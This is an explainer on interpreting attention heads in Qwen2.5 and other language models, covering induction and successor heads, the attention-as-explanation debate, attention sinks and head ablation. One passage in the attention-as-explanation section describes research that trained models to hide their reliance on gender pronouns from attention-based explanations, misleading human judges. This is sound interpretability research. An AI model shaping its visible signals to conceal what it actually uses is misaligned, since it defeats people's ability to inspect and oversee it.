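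Take a token in the seventh chunk of A, B, A, C, B, C, A, B, C. It has six candidate successors, one in each earlier chunk, and those in chunks 1 and 3 come from the matching context. Here are four invented heads, each of which puts 0.60 of its attention on successors:

| Invented head | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 (A) | 4 (C) | 5 (B) | 6 (C) | Entropy (bits) | Matching share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
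| Even | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.58 | 0.33 |
| Latest | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| First | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| Matching | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.56 | 0.90 |

For the matching head, the shares of the two A chunks are 0.26 / 0.60 and 0.28 / 0.60, totalling 0.90, compared with 2/6 by chance. Its entropy of 1.56 bits corresponds to about 2.9 equally weighted candidates. Entropy separates the even head from the other three but hardly separates those three from one another, so it needs to be reported with the shares for each position.

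The matching share can also mislead. The "first" head scores 0.77, more than twice the chance level, because the first chunk happens to be an A, although the head's weights don't depend on context. In the eighth chunk, a B, the same head would still put most of its weight on chunk 1, and its matching share would fall below chance. Averaging over many random orders removes this advantage, because the first chunk is then no more likely to match than any other. A single sequence, like the one behind the published map of head 7, can't remove it.

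It is also better to compute the entropy of each row and then average the entropies than to average the rows first. Suppose a head puts all its successor attention on one repetition for each token, but on a different repetition for different tokens. Every row has an entropy of 0, but the average of the rows looks even and has a high entropy, which would wrongly suggest that the head attends to everything. The total $M_t$ also belongs in the results, because a head can have a clear preference among successors while giving them only 2 per cent of its attention.

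### Recency and serial order in other models

Other researchers have measured similar preferences, mostly in a model's predictions. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj and colleagues gave several models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. They averaged the next-token probabilities over 5,000 orderings and sorted them by lag, each word's distance in the list from the repeated word's first occurrence. In both the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the probability peaked at lag +1, the word right after that occurrence. Memory researchers call this tendency to continue in the original order serial recall.

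The peak was narrow and very low, at about 0.002 in the base model. One repeated word is weak evidence that a whole list is starting again. When the prompt contained examples of lists followed by exact copies, both versions assigned the next item in order a probability of 0.97, so the strength of successor prediction depends heavily on the preceding text. This design can't test for a preference between successors because each repeated word has only one successor.

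Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, repeated one "anchor" token several times with random tokens in between, so that a different token followed each occurrence. They then compared the probabilities of these successors at the end of the text. All seven models tested raised the successors' probabilities, but by different amounts depending on position. The increase was largest for late successors in Mistral and early ones in Falcon-Mamba. In Gemma, the largest increase moved from the middle towards the end as the number of repetitions grew.

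Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state and has no attention heads. A preference for early or late successors in a model's predictions therefore doesn't show that any attention head has that preference. A head's preference also may not appear in the predictions, because heads like 1 and 6 in layer 15 could partly cancel out when the model adds up their outputs. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that attention sinks at the start of a text might make transformers favour early occurrences. That could be relevant to head 6, whose favoured repetition begins where a sink usually forms.

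Head 7's attention to the tokens around each successor resembles a pattern that *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports in GPT-2 Small. One induction head's scores, averaged by lag, were higher for tokens within two places of the earlier occurrence than for those four or more places away. They were also higher for tokens after that occurrence than for those before it. Likewise, after people recall one word from a list, they tend to recall another that was near it in the list, more often a later one.

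A model of human memory known as CMR (contextual maintenance and retrieval) explains this by a context that changes slowly. Each word is stored with a record $\mathbf{t}_i$ of what came recently:

$$\mathbf{t}_i = \rho\,\mathbf{t}_{i-1} + \beta\,\mathbf{t}_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here $\mathbf{t}_i^{\text{IN}}$ is the context associated with the new word, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the record changes. With $\beta$ below 1, neighbouring words have similar records, so a cue for one partly retrieves the others. When Ji-An and colleagues fitted this model to the scores of the 20 strongest induction heads across 12 language models, the mean squared error averaged 0.11. A bell-shaped curve with the same number of parameters had an error of 1.0.

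The good fit describes the shape of the scores but doesn't establish that the heads work like human memory. Ji-An and colleagues also used scores from before the softmax. The softmax concentrates weight on the highest scores, so a wide curve of scores can become a narrow stripe in the attention pattern. Head 7's spread is visible in the pattern itself, but measuring it would require the attention at lags 0 and +2 as well as at the successor, because the shares defined above leave out those neighbours.

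### Sequences with nested structure

In their larger study, Saanum and colleagues replaced the Shakespeare phrase with many sequences of random tokens. To make a second-order sequence, they draw a small set of tokens, put them in several different orders, repeat each ordering a fixed number of times and shuffle the resulting chunks. Here is a short version with three tokens and three orderings:

> a b c | c b a | b c a | a b c | b c a | c b a

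In this text, the token after "c" depends on the chunk: "a" follows it in the ordering "b c a", and "b" follows it in "c b a". The main experiments use eight tokens in four orderings, each repeated eight times, which makes 8 × 4 × 8 = 256 tokens.

To build third-order sequences, the researchers treat the second-order chunks as units and arrange them in several fixed orders, as they did with the tokens, then repeat and shuffle the resulting larger chunks. With four tokens per small chunk, four small chunks per large chunk, and four different large chunks that each appear eight times, the text has 512 tokens. The first token of the next small chunk is now often predictable too, but predicting it requires knowing which small chunks came before.

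For second-order sequences, a head's score is how often a token attends to a successor of its earlier occurrence in a chunk with the same ordering. The third-order score is stricter because it counts only attention to earlier copies of the same large chunk, and only at the 3 of the chunk's 16 tokens where one small chunk predictably follows another.

These scores can count attention as wrong even when it would support the right prediction. In the short version above, "b" comes right before "c" in both "a b c" and "b c a", so attending to the "c" in the other ordering would still supply the right token. With random orderings of eight tokens, a token that has a successor in one ordering has a one in eight chance of having the same successor in another. The scores therefore measure attention to the right context, which is related but not identical to attention to the right word.

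If each of $P$ orderings occurs $N$ times, the probability that any given earlier chunk matches the current one by chance is $(N-1)/(NP-1)$, because one of the $N$ copies is the current chunk itself. This chance level is 23 per cent for the main second-order task. Saanum and colleagues state a chance level of 33 per cent for one experiment, which would fit three orderings in a long sequence. Three orderings that occur three times each would give 25 per cent.

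Saanum and colleagues ran the test on the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. All three had adaptive induction heads, which came to attend to the correct context, in later layers. The induction heads in earlier layers were static, meaning that their attention did not come to favour that context. Zeroing the outputs of all the induction heads reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's predictions to chance. This links the heads to the task as a group, but doesn't distinguish the contribution of the adaptive heads from that of the static ones.

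The published curves average the five best-performing heads over 32 sequences. This is reasonable evidence that such heads exist, but it exaggerates how well a typical induction head does, especially if the heads were selected and scored on the same sequences. Some heads outside the list of induction heads also attended to the correct context, so a search for context-sensitive attention that starts from the standard induction test will miss them.

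A static head can work as well as an adaptive one. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) studies small transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. If "b" followed "a" three times and "c" followed it once, equal attention to all four successors gives "b" three quarters of the weight, which matches its frequency. The tokens before each "a" would not improve the prediction. Equal attention is a handicap only when the context determines which successor comes next.

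The difference between layers fits how information builds up in the model, since a head in layer 19 can use the results of 19 earlier layers, while a head in layer 2 can use the results of only two. Saanum and colleagues trace the adaptive heads' behaviour to "context-matching heads", which carry forward information about preceding tokens.

### The same heads on ordinary sentences

Saanum and colleagues also tested two heads on a sentence about visiting San Antonio, where the writer saw the Alamo, and San Francisco, home of the Golden Gate Bridge. The sentence ends "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". Head 19-3, which had scored well on the random sequences, attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco". Head 2-3, which had shown no adaptation, attended to both about equally.

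The sentence alone can't show whether a head uses context or position, because "Antonio" is the first successor of "San", and a head that favours first occurrences, like head 6 in layer 15, would also pick it. The appendix therefore tests 16 sentences, each in two versions with the order of the two candidates swapped. Across these 32 prompts, adaptive heads still favoured the correct word on average and static heads had no such preference, so position can't explain the result. The two versions of a sentence share nearly all their words, though, so the evidence is closer to 16 independent cases than to 32.

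The sentences also require a different strategy from the random sequences. In a second-order sequence, the words before the current token have already appeared in the same order. In the San Antonio sentence, "the Alamo" comes shortly before "San Francisco" and only after "San Antonio", so a head that compared preceding words literally would favour the wrong city. The key that head 19-3 uses at "Antonio" can't include "Alamo" either, because a token's vectors contain nothing from later in the text.

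The link must come either from the model's knowledge that the Alamo is in San Antonio, or from an earlier layer that connected the two names at the word "Alamo" and passed the connection to the final "San". Saanum and colleagues allow that such information could come from both the prompt and training. Other prompts in the set depend on counting the letters in a surname, or on knowing that New Orleans has southern cuisine. The results show that adaptive heads attend to the right word in a range of situations, but not that they follow the same rule as in the random sequences.

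A few items need checking before reuse. In one, the model has to complete "grand" after a text that mentions "granddad" and "grandmum". That item has a repeated token only if the tokenizer splits both words after "grand". Another, which uses "backhand" and "backspin", has no correct answer filled in.

### Is the change in attention learning?

Both studies describe heads as learning. In the broad sense of in-context learning, this only means that the model predicts later tokens better because of what came earlier, and the results support that. Saanum and Schulz go further and suggest an adaptive mechanism, "perhaps involving a prediction error signal", in which the head's rule changes as the text goes on. But a fixed rule could produce a similar map if it had nothing to match at the beginning.

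The order A, B, A, C, B, C, A, B, C shows how. The last column below assumes a fixed rule that gives each successor from the matching context 20 times the weight of any other:

| Chunk | Matching chunks among the earlier ones | Matching share, even attention | Matching share, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | none | – | – |
| 2 (B) | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (A) | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 4 (C) | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
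| 5 (B) | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 6 (C) | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 7 (A) | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 8 (B) | 2 of 7 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 9 (C) | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

There is no matching context before the third chunk, so attention in the first two can't show a preference for one under any rule. The accounts differ at the third chunk, where a fixed rule would immediately favour the matching successor. Saanum and Schulz, however, describe head 7's attention as even over the first three chunks. This is some evidence for a rule that changes, if their plotted sequence began with A, B, A. But they give that order only as an example and report no figures for the third chunk.

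Averaging over many sequences can also make a fixed rule look like learning in the larger study's curves. In the second-order task, the second chunk has an earlier match in 23 per cent of random orders, the fifth in 66 per cent and the tenth in 94 per cent. Unless the average leaves out chunks without a match, a head with a fixed rule would produce a curve that climbs steeply over the first 80 tokens and then levels off.

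Fixed rules of this kind are well documented. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows mathematically that the ordinary induction circuit can compare whole contexts. It scores each earlier position by how many of the preceding tokens match the current ones and gives it a weight that grows exponentially with the overlap. If $o_j$ is the number of matching tokens before candidate $j$, a simple version is

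$$p_j = \frac{e^{\lambda o_j}}{\sum_{k \in S_t} e^{\lambda o_k}}$$

With $\lambda = 1.5$, a candidate gets $e^3$, or about 20, times the weight of one with two fewer matching tokens. The table assumes this factor. A large $\lambda$ puts nearly all the weight on the longest match, while a small one leaves some for shorter matches. The same rule applies throughout the text, and only the overlaps change.

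Experiments on smaller models suggest the same. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of the effect of two induction heads in a two-layer model comes from matching a single token. The test replaced the information on every route through the heads that would be irrelevant if they only matched a single token. The simplest version of this explanation accounted for 28.2 per cent of the heads' effect on the loss, and a more generous version accounted for 48.6 per cent. Allowing more routes to the keys from the matched token explained little more, which suggested that the heads also use tokens further back.

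*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) describes two heads in one layer of GPT-2 Small that differ in how long a match they need. On repeated random tokens, head 5.5 has an induction score of about 0.7 when only one token matches. Head 5.1 stays below 0.3 with one matching token and rises above 0.7 with longer matches. The researchers then took passages from the training data in which at least two tokens matched, and changed the first occurrence so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's remained at 0.43. On a map of the three shuffled phrases, a head like 5.1 would look adaptive and one like 5.5 would look static, although both follow fixed rules.

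Matching longer runs of tokens could account for most of the second-order results in Qwen2.5-1.5B. From the second token of a chunk onwards, the current and previous tokens usually identify the ordering, since another ordering contains the same pair only one time in eight. Third-order sequences are more demanding because, at the end of a four-token chunk, the nearest evidence about which chunk comes next is usually the fifth token back, counting the current one. A head would need to match a run of at least five tokens or use a summary from earlier layers.

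The phrase "latent contexts" suggests such a summary, in which the model would represent which ordering it is in and not just which tokens came before. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) looked for something similar in an eight-layer transformer trained on artificial languages, where hidden states determine the possible next tokens. One head attended to tokens that followed earlier copies of the last two tokens. It didn't appear to favour tokens produced in the same hidden state, as it might have if the model had worked out the true process. That model had one head per layer and a different task, so the result doesn't establish whether Qwen2.5-1.5B forms such a summary.

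Evidence also suggests that models can use a matching context after seeing it only once. In a second experiment, Bajaj and colleagues embedded five three-token episodes in random text, 200 tokens apart. Each episode had a unique cue, a shared anchor and a unique target. At the end of the text, they repeated one cue and the anchor. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the matching target the highest probability in most positions, with smaller peaks for the other targets. Matching the cue and anchor together would produce this result without any practice. The experiment measured the output of a larger model, so it doesn't show which rule any single head in Qwen2.5-1.5B follows.

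A direct test of whether head 7's rule adapts would keep the matching problem the same and vary only how much repeating text came before it. One could run the sequence A, B, A on its own and again after several shuffled chunks of unrelated tokens that follow the same repeating structure. The final A would have the same candidates and matching runs in both texts. If the head followed a fixed rule, its matching share at each position in the final A should be about the same in both texts, apart from any effect of the longer text. A control with equally long filler that doesn't repeat would measure that effect. A higher share after the repeating text than after the control would be evidence that the rule adapts. Neither study of Qwen2.5-1.5B reports this comparison, so "adaptive" is safest as a description of where a head's attention goes over the course of a text.

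## When do attention weights mislead about what a head does?

Attention weights show directly which tokens a head attends to, but they are much weaker evidence of what the head contributes to a prediction. The main experiments on this problem date from 2019, when researchers disagreed about whether attention weights can explain the output of text classifiers.

### The debate over attention as explanation

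Most of these classifiers used a recurrent network that read a text word by word in both directions and produced one vector per word. An attention layer took a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer turned that average into a label. Because there were so few weights between the words and the label, people often presented the words with the largest attention weights as the reasons for the label.

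Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's input. The average rank correlation was about 0.37 on film reviews and 0.1 on newsgroup posts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

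For the second test, they kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times per text. The prediction often hardly changed, even when one word had received a large weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", but the score was 0.01 with either set. Medical records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few telling words decided those cases. Moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

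Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Zeroing the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than zeroing a random one, so the weights contained some information about importance. But in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither change altered the predicted label.

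They then removed items one at a time, in order of either gradient or attention, until the label changed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without that mixing, attention was about as good a guide as gradients, or better.

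Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for every text, which doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests, three of which are described here. The first makes all the weights equal. On one news dataset, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The classifier barely needs its attention weights on that dataset, so shuffling them can't reveal much about attention. The second test trains the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. The third imposes the trained weights on a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On diabetes records, this network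 scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights, so the trained weights contained useful information about which words matter.

For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while attending differently. It succeeded, but its attention differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's substitute weights had suggested was possible. On three of four datasets, the simple network performed poorly when given this model's weights (0.503 for diabetes). Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which reflects how the model actually reached its prediction. They agreed that their results should worry anyone who expects attention to provide the one faithful explanation.

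Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide what they use. They added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the attention on a chosen set of words $\mathcal{I}$:

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_j\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on word $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One task was to label biographies as male or female, where the correct label depended only on the pronouns. In BERT, a transformer, the penalty reduced the largest share of attention that any head put on the pronouns from 99.7 per cent to less than 0.001 per cent. Accuracy fell only from 100 per cent to 99.8 or 99.9 per cent. It was 72.8 per cent when the pronouns were missing, so the model with the penalty was still using them. In a related task, three people judged from highlighted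 biographies whether gender had influenced the predicted occupation. They said it had in 66 per cent of cases with ordinary attention and in none with the manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender.

### What this means for a single head

These experiments test which words are responsible for a prediction. The claim that head 1 in layer 15 attends mostly to the previous repetition of a phrase is only about its attention weights, so finding other weights that give the same prediction doesn't refute it. The debate is relevant to claims about what a head contributes. For example, heads 1 and 6 have different attention patterns, but these may hardly affect the prediction.

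The differences in architecture also matter. Serrano and Smith did not test self-attention or multi-head attention. They also note that whether the predicted label changes would be too coarse a measure for a language model, because almost any disturbance might change the most likely word. Pruthi and colleagues did test a transformer, but they restricted its attention and trained it to mislead. Their result shows that a model can rely heavily on tokens that get low attention weights, but not that this is common in models trained only to predict text.

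Attention weights can also be nearly the same when a model behaves very differently. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention in a language model instructed not to use a certain word. The average weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it did not. The average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads, so they could hide a change in a few of them. If one head in a layer of twelve doubled its weight from 0.01 to 0.02, the layer's average would rise by less than 0.001.

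### Short vectors, long vectors

According to *Order in the Court* (2021), the criticism prompted several attempts to improve attention-based explanations, including methods that take the size of the vectors into account. The length of what a head adds at token $t$ from token $j$ is

$$c_{t,j} = A_{t,j}\,\lVert W_O^h v_j \rVert$$

Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.9 and a transformed value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2. Multiplying weight by length gives contributions of 0.09 and 0.2, so the second token contributes more than twice as much with a ninth of the weight.

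Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) introduced this measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* and applied it to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT's heads often put large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the separator's vectors tended to be shortest where the weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. For tokens other than special tokens, commas and full stops, the correlation was only −0.06. Vector lengths within a head typically varied by about a fifth around their average, so for ordinary words the weights often approximated the contributions fairly well. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, which the weights alone would not show.

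Every value vector in Qwen2.5-1.5B includes the value bias $b_V$, which complicates the measure. A bias with a large norm would make all tokens appear to contribute similar amounts. Leaving $b_V$ out of $v_j$ avoids this, but it would overstate the contribution of any token where the bias nearly cancels the rest of the value, which may happen at some tokens. Computing the measure with and without $b_V$ shows whether the choice matters.

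Length also doesn't measure direction. Two contributions of length 0.2 that point in opposite directions add up to zero, and a long contribution may have no effect on the words a researcher is studying.

### Information from other tokens

By the time a token's vector reaches layer 15, fifteen earlier layers have added to it. In the text about the banks, the vector at "flooded" may contain information about "river", so a head that attends there could pass on information about the word, its context, or both. Induction depends on this kind of mixing, because it needs a token's vector to carry information about the previous token.

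To measure how much attention weights can hide, Pruthi and colleagues trained a recurrent model to give pronouns almost no attention, then set the remaining weights on them to zero. The model still classified over 99 per cent of biographies correctly, because the vectors of neighbouring words contained information about the pronouns. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in a model that did not mix information between words before its attention layer. During training, that model had compensated for the low weights by making the pronouns' vectors much longer.

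A token's vector in Qwen2.5-1.5B can contain information only from that token and the text before it, so attention to the token narrows the possible source of the information to that span. To narrow it further, a researcher could replace "river" with another word, leave "flooded" in place, and measure how much the value vector at "flooded" changes. Weighting attention by vector length doesn't help, because the length doesn't indicate which words the vector describes.

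### What later layers do with the output

A head's contribution also has to survive the rest of the model. Each later layer rescales the residual stream before using it, which makes an addition to a long vector count for less. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, derive a formula for this while studying training updates, but the same algebra applies to anything a head adds. For a small addition $\delta$ to a vector $x$ with root mean square $r(x)$, and ignoring the learned scaling, the rescaled vector changes by about

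$$\frac{\delta_\perp}{r(x)}$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the addition at right angles to $x$. The part along $x$ makes almost no difference. If $\delta_\perp$ has length 2, the rescaled vector changes by about 2 when $r(x)$ is 1 and by 0.04 when it is 50.

Other heads may also cancel the head's contribution, or later layers may not use the direction it points in. Either might explain why Pythia-160M predicted repeated tokens badly despite its high-scoring head.

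The weight matrices can partly show which later heads could use a head's contribution. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures how much the directions one head can write overlap with those another can read. For heads of size 128, the score ranges from 0 to 128. Two random sets of 128 directions in a stream of 1,536 numbers would score 128² / 1,536, or about 11, on average. In a two-layer model, the strongest overlaps between outputs and keys were between heads that attend one token back and the top induction head, as the usual account of induction requires. A large overlap shows that one head could influence another, but not that it does so on a given text.

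### Attention sinks

The biggest mismatch between weight and contribution usually occurs at the first token. Researchers often detect an attention sink by averaging a head's weight on the first token over all reading tokens:

$$a^h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^h_{t,1}$$

The test then counts the heads for which this value exceeds 0.3. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 100 passages of 64 tokens and found that about 82 per cent of heads in Qwen2-7B met the threshold.

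Kiya and colleagues warn that the measure depends on text length. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of $1/t$ when reading from token $t$. This weight averages 0.07 over 64 tokens but 0.31 over nine, which is enough to count as a sink. Short prompts need a higher threshold or a comparison with even attention.

The softmax encourages sinks because it makes every row sum to 1. Lowering all of a head's scores by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged, so a head can't reduce its output simply by scoring every token low. It can do so by putting its weight on a token with a short value vector. Write $a$ for the weight on the first token and $A'_{t,j} = A_{t,j}/(1-a)$ for the other weights, rescaled to sum to 1. The head output is then

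$$z_t = a\,v_1 + (1-a)\sum_{j=2}^{t} A'_{t,j}\,v_j$$

If $v_1$ is close to zero and $a$ is 0.9, the head passes on a tenth of what it would otherwise take from the other tokens, so attention to the sink controls how strong the head's output is.

Several findings support this account. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has unusually small value vectors and keys distinct from those of other tokens. In models trained with an extra learned key that belonged to no token, the sink moved from the first token to that key, and the models performed about as well. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) suggests a related benefit, that sinks keep the model from mixing information between tokens too much.

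The first token becomes the attention sink because it can attend only to itself. Every other token's attention output is an average of several value vectors, which partly cancel, while the first token's output comes from a single one. Peng and colleagues show that feed-forward layers in Llama models amplify this unmixed output into a very long vector. Within two layers, the vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the first token is, so later heads can easily attend to it.

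Kiya and colleagues tested the idea by forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every layer. In Qwen2-7B, the share of heads with a sink at that token rose from 0 to 51 per cent. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that causal masking, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, was enough to produce first-token sinks even in two-layer attention networks with no position encoding, trained on sequences in which no position was special.

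*BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink is more than a place for surplus attention and contains structured, global information that affects the output. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the first token's vector can't contain anything about the rest of the text. If two texts begin with the same token, each head's value vector there is the same in both. The amount of this fixed vector that a head adds can vary, and may still affect the prediction.

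### The first token in Qwen2.5

Many models begin every text with a special start token, but Peng and colleagues list Qwen among those that do not. The first token in Qwen2.5-1.5B is therefore the first token of the text itself. In the text about the banks, for example, it is "In". An analysis tool may add a start token, so a researcher should check the token list for each recorded run.

A sink can form without a start token. Kiya and colleagues obtained the figure of 82 per cent for Qwen2-7B without a start token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that models trained without a fixed start token still form a sink on the first token, though a slightly weaker one. Removing the start token from a model trained with it can have a larger effect, depending on the model. Peng and colleagues found that the share of heads with a sink fell from 87 to 2 per cent in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B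 it fell only from 94 to 89 per cent, and the difference disappeared after the first two layers. Results from models that depend on a start token may not apply to Qwen2.5.

The key bias $b_K$ in Qwen2.5-1.5B is part of every token's key, whereas the extra key in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* is separate from the tokens and can receive attention weight itself. Without rotary position encoding, $b_K$ would add the same amount to every score in a row and cancel out in the softmax, but rotary encoding makes that amount depend on the distance between the tokens. A preference for distant tokens could raise the first token's score, but it would usually raise the second and third tokens' scores almost as much, so it would not easily explain a sink on one token.

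Kiya and colleagues also gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. In Qwen2-7B, the share of heads with a sink fell only from 82 to 79 per cent, which is further evidence against distance as the explanation. The query bias $b_Q$ is more likely to contribute. It gives a head a constant preference for keys that point in a particular direction, and the first token's key may point that way in almost every text. These experiments don't isolate $b_Q$ or the key bias $b_K$, and they don't include Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direct test would record the input to one layer, set $b_K$ or $b_Q$ to zero, and recompute that layer's attention patterns from the same input.

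### How a sink distorts comparisons

A shared sink can make different heads look similar, as noted earlier, and sinks of unequal size can make similar heads look different. Here are three invented heads reading from the same token:

| Invented head | First token | Matching successor | Other successor | Unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
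| R | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Heads P and R give more weight to opposite successors, but the cosine similarity of their rows is 0.99. Heads P and Q have the same relative weights on the tokens after the first, but their similarity is only 0.50. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the rest of each row changes the similarity to 0.64 for P and R and 1.00 for P and Q. With a threshold of 0.3 on the raw weight for the matching successor, Q would pass and P would fail.

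The same problem can arise when comparing two texts. If a head's weight on a successor falls from 0.48 to 0.12, the successor's share of the non-sink weight may have fallen, or the head may only have put more weight on the sink. The rescaled weights distinguish the two cases. They equal the weights the softmax would produce if the first token were missing from that row and all other scores stayed the same.

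Rescaling also removes information, because Q passes on about four times as much from the successors as P does if their vectors are equally long. The sink weight should therefore appear next to the rescaled weights, averaged over every row except the first, where it is always 1. Rounding errors matter more in rows with very little attention left after removing the sink. In bfloat16, a stored weight of 0.98 can be off by about 0.002, which is a tenth of the remaining 0.02, so adding up the other weights is more accurate than subtracting the sink weight from 1.

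The successor shares defined earlier leave out the first token, which can't be a successor because nothing comes before it. A sum over the whole first repetition of a phrase would include that token, which matters for head 6 in layer 15 because this head seems to favour the first repetition. A sink appears as a vertical stripe on an attention map, while attention to successors appears as a diagonal. Putting an unrelated token in front of the phrase would normally move the sink outside the phrase without changing any distances within the text. If head 6 still favoured the first repetition, the sink could not be the reason.

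Positions after the first are also worth checking for sinks. Kiya and colleagues found that when a text begins with several copies of one token, all of them can take on the properties of the first position, and Peng and colleagues note that sinks can form at punctuation.

### What a pattern can support

Once attention to the sink is separated out, a pattern can support a precise description, such as "on 200 random sequences, this head put 40 per cent of its attention on the first token and three quarters of its successor attention on the matching context". This description applies only to texts of that kind, since the head may behave differently on others. Patterns can also help rule out explanations. If a head gives a token a weight of zero, it takes nothing directly from that token's vector at that step, though the same information may reach it through another token.

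A claim about how a head affects the prediction has to be tested with an intervention. Suppose a head attends from the last "bank" to "flooded", and a researcher thinks this helps the model predict "flooded" instead of "closed". If so, replacing the head's output with its average over other texts should reduce the difference between the two words' scores. If the difference stays the same, the head still attends to "flooded", but the researcher has no evidence that the model needs it to.

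## How is a head ablated, and what does the result show?

To ablate an attention head, a researcher replaces its output with something less informative and measures how the model's behaviour changes. If the model does worse, it was probably using the head's output. For example, Saanum and colleagues found that performance dropped to chance when they removed all the induction heads from Qwen2.5-1.5B. How to interpret this drop depends on what they replaced the outputs with, which other heads they used for comparison, and how later layers responded.

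### The steps of an ablation

To run an ablation experiment, a researcher chooses a head, a replacement for its output, the tokens where the replacement applies, a measure and a control. In the text about the banks, the researcher might replace the output of head 19-3 at the last "bank" with its average over other texts, compare the scores of "flooded" and "closed" before and after, and repeat the test with other heads as a control.

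The replacement has to be made before the layer's output matrix, where each head's output fills its own block of 128 numbers. After that matrix, every number mixes contributions from all twelve heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed a block after the matrix. On a copying task in GPT-2 Small, the head effects from the wrong and correct versions had a correlation of only 0.057 across the model's 144 heads, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The same mistake would run without an error in Qwen2.5-1.5B, because the matrix's output, like its input, has 1,536 numbers and can be divided into twelve blocks of 128. Zeroing the value vectors would also be wrong, because six heads share each set.

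An ablation tests different things depending on which tokens it covers. Replacing the head's output only at the last "bank" tests what the head contributes at that token. Replacing it at every token also removes its output at earlier tokens, which later heads may have used. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) never changes the special start token, because heads may attend to it when nothing else in the text stands out. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, zeroing an early head's output at the first token could similarly disturb the attention sink, so it is safer to leave that token unchanged.

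Accuracy can fail to show the effect of an ablation when it starts near zero or 100 per cent. GPT-2 Small got 99.5 per cent of Huang's copying examples right and none of the arithmetic examples. Accuracy of zero can't fall further, and accuracy near 100 per cent can stay the same when the model becomes less confident, since a right answer whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.5 is still the model's first choice. The logarithm of the right answer's probability changes in both cases, and so does the logit difference, which is the right answer's score minus the score of a chosen wrong answer.

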